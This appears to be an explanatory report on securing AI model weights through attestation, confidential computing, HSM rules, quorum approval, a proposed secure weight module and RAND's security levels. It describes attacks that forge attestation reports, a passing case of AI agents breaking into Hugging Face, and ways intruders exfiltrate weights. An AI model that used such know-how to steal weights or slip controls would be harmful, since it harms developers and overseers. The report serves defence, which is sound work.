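AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a procedure similar to the one for enclaves. The developer builds a machine image and records its reference measurements. A virtual security chip called NitroTPM can then produce an attestation document for a server started from that image. KMS checks the measurements in the document against the key policy and encrypts its reply with a public key from the document.

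This protection is weaker than an enclave's. An enclave separates a small program from everything else on the server, but here the operating system, GPU drivers and model software all run inside the same boundary. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the measurements reflect the server's state when it started, and later persistent changes affect them only after a restart. If an intruder breaks in through the model software an hour after startup, the measurements still match. The intruder could presumably get a new attestation document containing their own public key, or copy the weights from memory.

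Whole-server attestation therefore stops a thief who has copied a credential or altered the machine image, but not one who exploits a flaw in the running software. Developers can make break-ins less likely by removing every way to log in, including for their own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests this for highly sensitive data. AWS also says its own operators cannot access a Nitro-based server or the data a customer sends to a GPU.

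### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the cloud provider for this can use a confidential virtual machine, as Microsoft did for its signing services. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which is designed to protect the virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor never has the key to the virtual machine's encrypted memory, and the processor detects attempts to tamper with that memory. A small separate processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine at launch and signs an attestation report with a key it derives from secrets set during manufacturing. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

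The weights also need protection on the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips do this. Hardware firewalls block the host from a protected region of the GPU's memory. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them from the processor to the GPU, which decrypts them only inside that region. The model's owner releases the decryption key after verifying the environment by attestation.

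*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that combines these parts to rent out computers belonging to anonymous strangers. Each virtual machine has an encrypted disk, and a key broker releases the disk's key only if the measurements match those recorded when the company prepared the machine. The machine must then attest again about every 72 minutes. Each time, the verifier sends a fresh random number that the new attestation must include, so an old attestation won't work. AWS KMS doesn't send a challenge like this and relies on the five-minute limit instead.

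Microsoft and Google also offer confidential virtual machines, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). For Google's related product, Confidential Space, a developer packages a program as a container and signs its measurements. Red Hat cites Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a service that lets model owners offer a model without exposing its weights outside the protected environment.

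A developer's choice between Nitro Enclaves and AMD's or Intel's technology depends largely on whose signature the key service relies on. On AWS, the same company runs the servers, signs the attestation documents and operates KMS. With AMD's or Intel's technology, the processor's maker attests to the environment, so the developer can verify it without trusting the cloud provider's hypervisor. But if someone extracts a processor's secret, the provider can't easily replace that secret.

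### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

In their paper, Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs present a reference design for running a model so that the model's owner, its users and the cloud provider don't have to trust one another. They assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the stored files.

The program in the enclave is a loader that can run many models. It contains no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them by reverse engineering. The host supplies the encrypted weights and relays messages to a key service, from which the enclave gets the data key much as it would on AWS. The program must do nothing with the weights except run the model, so the paper recommends that all the parties be able to audit its source code.

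GPUs can fit into this design in two main ways. If the GPU supports confidential computing, either it receives the key and the host only forwards encrypted data, or an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. If it doesn't, hardware features must ensure that only the enclave can access the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this second approach "is not airtight", because the weights travel to the GPU unencrypted.

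The paper also compares three places for the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS | It is convenient and may already support attestation | An intruder with an administrator's account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine belonging to the model's owner | Nobody can gain access by editing a cloud policy | The owner has to build a secure key service and check attestation documents correctly |
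| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected environment | It is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires the third option for the most dangerous models, which need protection against leading state-sponsored attackers. This option would also remove the decryption oracle from the network, since a thief could reach a key service inside the enclave only by breaking into the enclave or getting it to misuse the key. The paper suggests the engineering would be difficult. One possible design keeps the key in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down.

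For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a model that runs on only a few servers. A busy service restarts servers at any hour, so it would need the key service online most of the time, unless enclaves that already hold the key could pass it to new ones.

The weights are also exposed before they are encrypted. If training takes place outside an enclave, the plaintext weights are on the training servers, and an intruder there can copy them without using the key service. The paper recommends either hardening those servers and destroying the plaintext once the encrypted copy is ready, or doing the final training inside an enclave.

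### Approved code with a flaw

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. According to Asad and colleagues, a report will give the correct measurement of a backdoored image, and the verifier has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy software.

A checkpoint loader can be small, but the software that runs a large model usually isn't. It may include an operating system kernel, PyTorch (a widely used machine learning library) and many smaller packages, and it processes requests from strangers. The Hugging Face agents got in through a program that processed uploaded files. If an approved enclave had contained a similar flaw, KMS would still have given it the data key because its measurement was correct, and the agents could have taken the weights from inside.

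Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also warn about enclaves that the developer no longer uses. If the developer releases a new version to fix a flaw but leaves the old measurement in the key policy, an intruder can start the old version, exploit the flaw and get the key. The developer should therefore remove a flawed version's measurement promptly, although this might leave servers unable to restart until the new version is ready.

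An intruder can also change the code before anyone measures it. A compromised build server could insert malicious code into the image, and the developer would then approve that image's measurement. Reproducible builds are a good check because two parties can build the image separately from the same source and compare the results, so the intruder would have to compromise both build systems. Comparing builds doesn't catch malicious code that is already in the source, which someone has to find by reading it.

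### Forging a report from an AMD Milan processor

In the attacks described so far, the thief has had to get around a genuine attestation. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that some AMD processors allow an attacker to forge one. They extracted the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, use to derive the keys that sign attestation reports.

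AMD had designed these keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each processor has its own root seed, and the firmware receives a value that depends on its version number. In simplified form, the chain starts with the root seed, *S*₂₅₅, and each step down applies a one-way hash function:

*S*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*S*ᵢ)

Firmware with version number *v* gets *S*ᵥ and signs reports with a key derived from it. Suppose version 5 has a flaw and version 9 repairs it. An attacker who exploits version 5 gets *S*₅ and can compute the values for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get *S*₉. A verifier that requires version 9 will reject anything the attacker signs. An attacker with the root seed, however, can compute the value for any version, including *S*₉, which takes 246 applications of the hash.

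Shen and Qin needed full administrative control of the host machine and the ability to rewrite the firmware in its flash memory, which server management tools often allow. They didn't need to open the machine. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the stored seed against reading but not against changes, and used this gap to recover the seed.

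An ordinary cloud customer doesn't have that much control over the host, but a malicious employee of the provider or an intruder who has taken over the host might. An attacker could also buy a Milan server and extract its seed at home. A key service that accepts any genuine AMD processor would accept reports signed with that machine's key.

The attacker can put anything in the forged report, so they enter the measurement of the developer's approved image, which usually isn't secret, and their own public key. The report passes the key service's checks for a valid signature from a genuine processor, current firmware and the right measurement, so the service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key. The attack doesn't require a running confidential virtual machine.

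AMD asked the researchers to keep the first flaw confidential until 12 May 2026, then published a security brief. On 29 April it had replied to their report on the second flaw that no action seemed necessary, because the attack works only after the first one, which relied on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD's protection against the 2021 flaw depended on the version-specific keys, which an attacker with the root seed can compute, and because the 2021 flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacturing the chip.

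### Attacks on the memory bus

Shen and Qin also review published physical attacks in which several research groups interfered with the memory modules outside the processor chip or with the memory bus that connects them to the chip. The table compares these attacks with the one on Milan.

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milan seed extraction (2026) | Administrative control of the host and its firmware | The seed for an AMD chip's attestation keys |
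| BadRAM | The ability to change the settings stored on a memory module, sometimes possible through software | Access to protected memory on AMD systems |
| Battering RAM | A cheap device on the bus of an older type of memory, DDR4 | Similar access, despite a check at startup |
| TEE.fail | A probe on the bus of the newer DDR5 memory | An Intel machine's certification key, and renewed leakage of information from AMD systems |

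TEE.fail is the most serious of these for key release. It obtained the Intel key that certifies the key used to sign a machine's attestations, so an attacker with the Intel key can forge them, as with the Milan seed.

The manufacturers usually say their technology protects against malicious software, not against someone with physical access to a running machine. Asad and colleagues, who work for the company Confidential.ai, say the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of scope. That decision is reasonable for a cloud data center with guards and locked racks, but it means a customer who distrusts the provider's software must still trust the provider with the hardware.

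AMD's current firmware nevertheless checks at startup for the kind of memory manipulation that BadRAM used, and records the check in the attestation. A developer can make key release conditional on this check. The check wouldn't stop Battering RAM, which starts manipulating memory after the machine has booted.

The service that Patidar and colleagues describe is much harder to secure than a cloud data center, because each provider has physical possession of the machine and may be hostile. The broker ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested, so a provider can't easily copy the disk and start it somewhere else. But a provider who extracted the key from their machine could send a forged attestation from the same address. Developers shouldn't send valuable weights to machines like these.

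### Accepting only listed machines

A key service can protect itself better by accepting reports only from particular processors. Each AMD chip signs its reports with its own key, and the verifier uses the chip's identifier to fetch the matching certificate. If the developer keeps a list of its own machines, the service will reject a forged report from a server an attacker bought, even though the signature is valid.

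The attacker would then have to extract the secret from a listed machine. The physical attacks require getting into the data center or recruiting someone who works there. The list gives much less protection for Milan machines, since an intruder who has taken over a listed host and can rewrite its firmware might extract the secret remotely. The safest course is to stop releasing keys to Milan machines. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation, so newer processors are a better choice, though not proven safe.

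A list of chip identifiers is easiest to maintain for servers that the developer owns or rents for its exclusive use. In a public cloud, the provider may start a virtual machine on any suitable server, so the developer might not know the chip's identifier in advance.

AWS KMS accepts attestation documents only from Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM, so it would reject a report forged with an AMD or Intel key. Developers who rely on it depend instead on AWS keeping its own signing key secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of such a key among the risks that the model's owner can't remove.

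Whichever attestation system they use, developers should keep the older restrictions too. If the key policy also requires a role's credential and a request from the developer's private network, an attacker can't get the key with a forged attestation document alone.

An attack on attestation also threatens files that thieves copied earlier. Someone who took an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key in 2025 could use a forged report to get the key unwrapped now, if the key service still accepts Milan processors. Unlike a stolen root key, the forged report works only while the service accepts it. By removing vulnerable processors from the policy, the developer can protect every checkpoint whose data key the thief hasn't yet obtained.

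## Hardware that enforces its own rules: Apple's key recovery and the proposed secure weight module

A key service that releases keys only to approved code still releases the data key once a request passes its checks. At AWS, those checks run on hosts outside the HSM. Some HSM owners instead write code that runs inside the HSM and applies its own rules. Hurst's examples on Unmitigated Risk include approval by several people, limits on the number of requests and time-of-day restrictions. He says Apple does this to make customers who recover their accounts less exposed to attacks by its staff.

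### Ten attempts at a security code

Apple customers can keep their passwords in iCloud Keychain, an encrypted store that their devices share. A customer who loses every device needs another way to get the keys to the store. *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, in Apple's platform security guide, describes a recovery service that keeps what the customer needs in an encrypted escrow record guarded by a cluster of HSMs.

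1. The customer logs in with their iCloud account and password, and responds to a text message sent to their registered phone number.
2. The customer enters their iCloud security code. The device proves to the HSM cluster that the customer knows the code, without sending the code to Apple.
3. Each HSM in the cluster checks separately that the customer has not used up the permitted attempts.
4. If a majority of the HSMs agree, the cluster unwraps the record and sends it to the device, which uses it to unlock the keychain.

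The service allows ten attempts. After several failures it locks the record, and the customer has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failure, the cluster destroys the record.

If the code is six random digits, a program with unlimited guesses would soon get through all million possibilities, but ten guesses have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance is higher for codes that people choose themselves, since an attacker would start with birthdays and repeated digits.

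The limit protects customers from Apple employees as well as from thieves who have their password and phone. An administrator who controls the iCloud servers can't reset the count, because the HSMs keep it. Even if an attacker tampered with one HSM in a cluster of five, the other four would outvote it.

Someone who knows the code and controls the account and the phone will still get the keychain. Apple also accepts that ten wrong guesses destroy the record, no matter who makes them.

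### Destroying the cards

Anyone who can change the firmware can remove the rules it enforces. Apple says it has destroyed the administrative access cards that would permit a change. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or read the private key, the cluster deletes the key. Apple then notifies the owners of the lost records, who can enroll again.

*Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (CircleID, 2016) reports that Apple put the cards through a blender. It discusses whether Apple could instead have kept two copies, one in chief executive Tim Cook's safe and the other with James Comey, then director of the FBI. It argues that this probably would not settle the dispute over police access to encrypted data. If copies existed, the ten-attempt limit would protect customers only until someone obtained the copies by theft, pressure or court order.

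Apple also gave up the ability to repair the firmware. If researchers found programming errors like those that Bedrune and Campana exploited, Apple would presumably have to install new HSMs and ask customers to enroll again. This tradeoff is reasonable because the HSMs perform a small operation that rarely needs to change. They check a code, count the attempts and release a short record, and customers who still have a device can replace a lost record.

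Little of this applies to a model server that starts unattended. A limit on failed attempts would not stop a thief who has the server's credential, because the thief would make none. A daily limit on successful requests would still allow the one request the thief needs. Deleting the root key at the first sign of tampering would be dangerous, because the developer could lose every checkpoint that had no other copy.

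### Approval by several people

Rules inside an HSM are more useful when people are present to approve operations. In quorum approval, the owner registers a group of approvers, each with their own credential, and the HSM performs an operation only after a set number of them authorize it.

Suppose a developer has seven approvers, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing control of their credential in a given year. If any one of them can authorize an export of the weights, the chance that a thief can do so during the year is about 13 percent. Requiring two approvers reduces it to 0.8 percent, and requiring three to 0.03 percent. These figures assume thefts are independent and a stolen credential keeps working until the end of the year. An intruder who takes over the company's login system might be able to impersonate all seven people at once, so each approver should have a separate hardware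 token that the HSM checks directly.

It matters where the approvals are counted. If an internal website collects them and then calls the KMS under its own role, an intruder with that role's credential can call the KMS directly without any approvals.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI developers, calls for two-person authorization of sensitive operations, especially those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, one of the two people must be from the most thoroughly vetted class of employee. The draft allows either approval software or split knowledge, in which no one person has the whole key. In the simplest form of split knowledge, the key is *K* = *A* ⊕ *B*, where *A* and *B* are random-looking strings held by different people and ⊕ combines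 them bit by bit. Neither string alone reveals anything about *K*, but the machine that combines them gets the whole key, so it should be an HSM.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every intentional full copy of the weights. It also suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

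This works because exports are rare. If a developer exports a checkpoint once a month, two approvers make 24 decisions a year between them, and they can ask who wants the copy and why. If the developer instead required two approvals every time one of 500 servers restarted, and each restarted weekly, staff would have to give 1,000 approvals a week, or one every ten minutes, day and night. They would probably soon approve everything without checking the requests.

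Handing the job to AI agents would not solve this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a second approver helps only if the two approvers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two AI agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both.

Human approval is better used to authorize the software that servers run, so that servers running an approved version can start unattended. The HSM or KMS would require a quorum to add a new version to the key policy. RAND's stricter recommendations also call for at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the code that handles weights. With that delay, an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

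### Keeping the weights inside the device

Quorums and counters control when an HSM releases a data key. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would make this release unnecessary by storing the weights and running the model inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The module would accept prompts and return results through a very simple interface, with no command for reading the weights.

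No such device exists yet. A developer would presumably use it as follows.

1. The module sends the developer an attestation that it is genuine and correctly configured.
2. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this module can decrypt them, and sends them over.
3. The module decrypts the weights into internal memory that nobody can read from outside.
4. A server sends the module a prompt, and the module returns the model's answer.

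A thief with the server's credential could send prompts, but only until the developer revoked it. Adobe was in a similar position in 2012, when it ended the misuse of its signing service by shutting the service down.

According to the proposal, today's enclaves and confidential GPUs rely on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Because it would do so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of its design are correct, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU. Two other claimed benefits are that the module could make it much harder for thieves to retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, and that governments could use it to verify international commitments about who can use a model.

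The agenda, which draws on interviews and a workshop with 14 participants, ranks the module eighth for importance. The module did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how difficult a project is and how much others are already doing. Confidential computing, which ranked fourth for importance, missed that list too. The sample is small, but the experts seem to have thought the module valuable and very hard to build.

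Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the agenda, also worked on the 2024 RAND report, which recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning. Because of this overlap, the workshop's ranking is better evidence of wider support than the appearance of the device in both documents. Lahav and two other co-authors of the agenda work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose this, and the recommendations they name as most likely to benefit the company concern testing, auditing and standards, not the module.

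### What engineers would have to build

The interface may be the hardest part of a secure weight module to design. Cryptographers have spent decades establishing which HSM operations are safe to offer, but Gekker and colleagues say there is no comparable work on running AI models.

RAND gives two examples of how an innocent-looking interface can fail. If an interface returns one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. At a million calls a second, copying a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. The second interface lets researchers run the model with any loss function they choose and returns the loss, a number that measures the model's error. This makes it easy for an engineer to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related gap in today's AI chips, which have no mechanism to stop an intruder from combining permitted operations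 to get data out.

Someone can use even a model's ordinary answers to train another model to behave like it, a technique called distillation. The module could return less detail, add noise to its results or block suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues consider preventing distillation an open problem for many uses. Distillation seems a much smaller loss than theft of the weights themselves, since the copy may be worse and the thief needs continued access to make it.

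The proposed module also needs its own chip, an accelerator that can only run models, with a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for prompts and results. Fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from leaking into the results area, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected.

The enclosure has to withstand attacks by governments, which the authors say FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed for. They cite leading firms' estimates that suitable tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think the complete module is probably several years from production.

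The last difficulty is loading the weights, because the developer has to send them, or a key to them, to every new module instead of releasing a data key to servers. An attacker who extracted the secret from one module could forge its attestation and receive the weights. Shen and Qin's attack would allow this with AMD's Milan processors. Quorum approval would suit loading well. If the module kept the weights through a restart, the developer would need to load them only once per module and model version, so people could check before each load that a real module was in the developer's own data center.

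### Speed, repairs and training

Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should slow the model by less than 10 percent. They expect the accelerator's design to limit performance more than the security features do. The accelerator would be difficult to build well, because a chip with a fixed set of operations has to compete with the latest GPUs and may not suit the next generation of models.

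Firmware updates also cause trouble because they change the measurements in a module's attestation, so the developer needs a secure way to approve each new version. Apple avoided this by making its firmware unchangeable, but an AI developer could hardly do the same with a device that has to run new models every few months.

Large models need several accelerators working together, so the maker has to decide how much to seal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of secure hardware for AI chips, considers enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, or a whole rack. A chip sealed on its own should ideally encrypt everything it sends out. Connections inside a sealed rack don't need that encryption, but replacing a failed part means breaking the seal, which would cause a tamper-responsive enclosure to disable the accelerators.

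The module is mainly meant for running models, though the proposal allows for other functions. Training constantly changes the weights, and researchers want to experiment with them. RAND suggests that researchers could fine-tune a model without reading its weights by using two narrow interfaces, one that runs the model forward and another that returns the error signals needed to adjust it. Nobody has shown that this is flexible enough for an AI laboratory's daily work.

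*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes other ways of binding a model to hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences can give a chip a fingerprint, and the developer can make the weights work only on the chip with the right fingerprint. A more radical approach is to build the weights permanently into the silicon, leaving no separate file to steal. The developer would need new chips for every new model, which might be acceptable for a small model that seldom changes.

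### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below. The table lists some of the measures for weights and their keys.

| Level | Attackers | Selected measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log access to them |
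| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Use stronger encryption and keep the keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restrict the software that can touch the weights, and require several people to approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limit outgoing data in hardware, and decrypt the weights only inside a confidential computing environment |
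| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate stored weights from every outside network, and allow no alternative way to recover keys |

Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a key management service (KMS) is SL2 advice, and RAND says SL2 does not account for insiders at all. A KMS handles requests from an intruder with a stolen service credential much as it handles an insider's, so a developer who stops at SL2 has little protection against attacks like those at Capital One or Hugging Face. The SL5 rule on key recovery resembles Apple's decision to destroy its cards.

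More general guidance often stops at about the same point. The deployment section of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption (including hardware-based encryption), secure servers and role-based access.

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build SL5 facilities for running trained models, using proven technologies such as data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND admits that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make these facilities unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facilities still need detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that they are feasible today is untested.

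The draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's top level, SL5, and aims to make it possible for leading developers by 2028 or 2029. It covers a whole organization. Developers would keep weights in "weight enclaves", which here are isolated groups of machines inside a single facility. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in these enclaves. Large transfers between facilities would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

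### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size can also protect it. If a facility's outgoing connection is slow enough, an intruder inside who has the plaintext weights still can't get them out in a useful time. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft.

For SL4, RAND suggests limiting a protected system's total output to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB checkpoint, this is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At six bytes a word, that is about 260 English words a second, enough to serve about nine customers at once if each received 30 words a second. Compressing the text would help somewhat, but a popular chatbot could not operate under this limit.

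If the developer gave each server its own limit instead of sharing one across the data center, an intruder who controlled 20 servers could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

This probably explains part of the disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The limits are better suited to models that a developer uses internally than to models it sells to the public. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

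Developers also need to set researchers' allowances carefully. As an example for SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take out 1 TB, but an intruder using all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also warns that compressed or partial copies may work well, and advises assuming that a model's effective size is no more than a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, the 50 accounts could take out a 1 TB model in two months, so a developer with a model of that size should set a much lower allowance.

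Envelope encryption can defeat the limit. A connection that carries 1,600 bytes a second would transmit a 32-byte data key in about 0.02 seconds. A thief who had already copied the encrypted checkpoint from an ordinary backup could then decrypt it outside. The limit therefore has to cover every copy of the encrypted weights, including backups and copies in other regions. The secure weight module would avoid this problem if the key that decrypts the weights never left it.

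### What developers say they do

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to model weights and had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold them. These are the company's own statements, and the limits may be far looser than the figures RAND suggests.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the draft, contributing doesn't imply endorsing all its contents. Their involvement also doesn't show that either company meets the requirements.

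In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart said that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to confine the weights increasingly to data centers. RAND's SL2 already requires developers to store weights only on servers. A thief can take a plaintext copy from a researcher's laptop without the HSM's approval, a quorum's signatures or a fast connection out of the data center.
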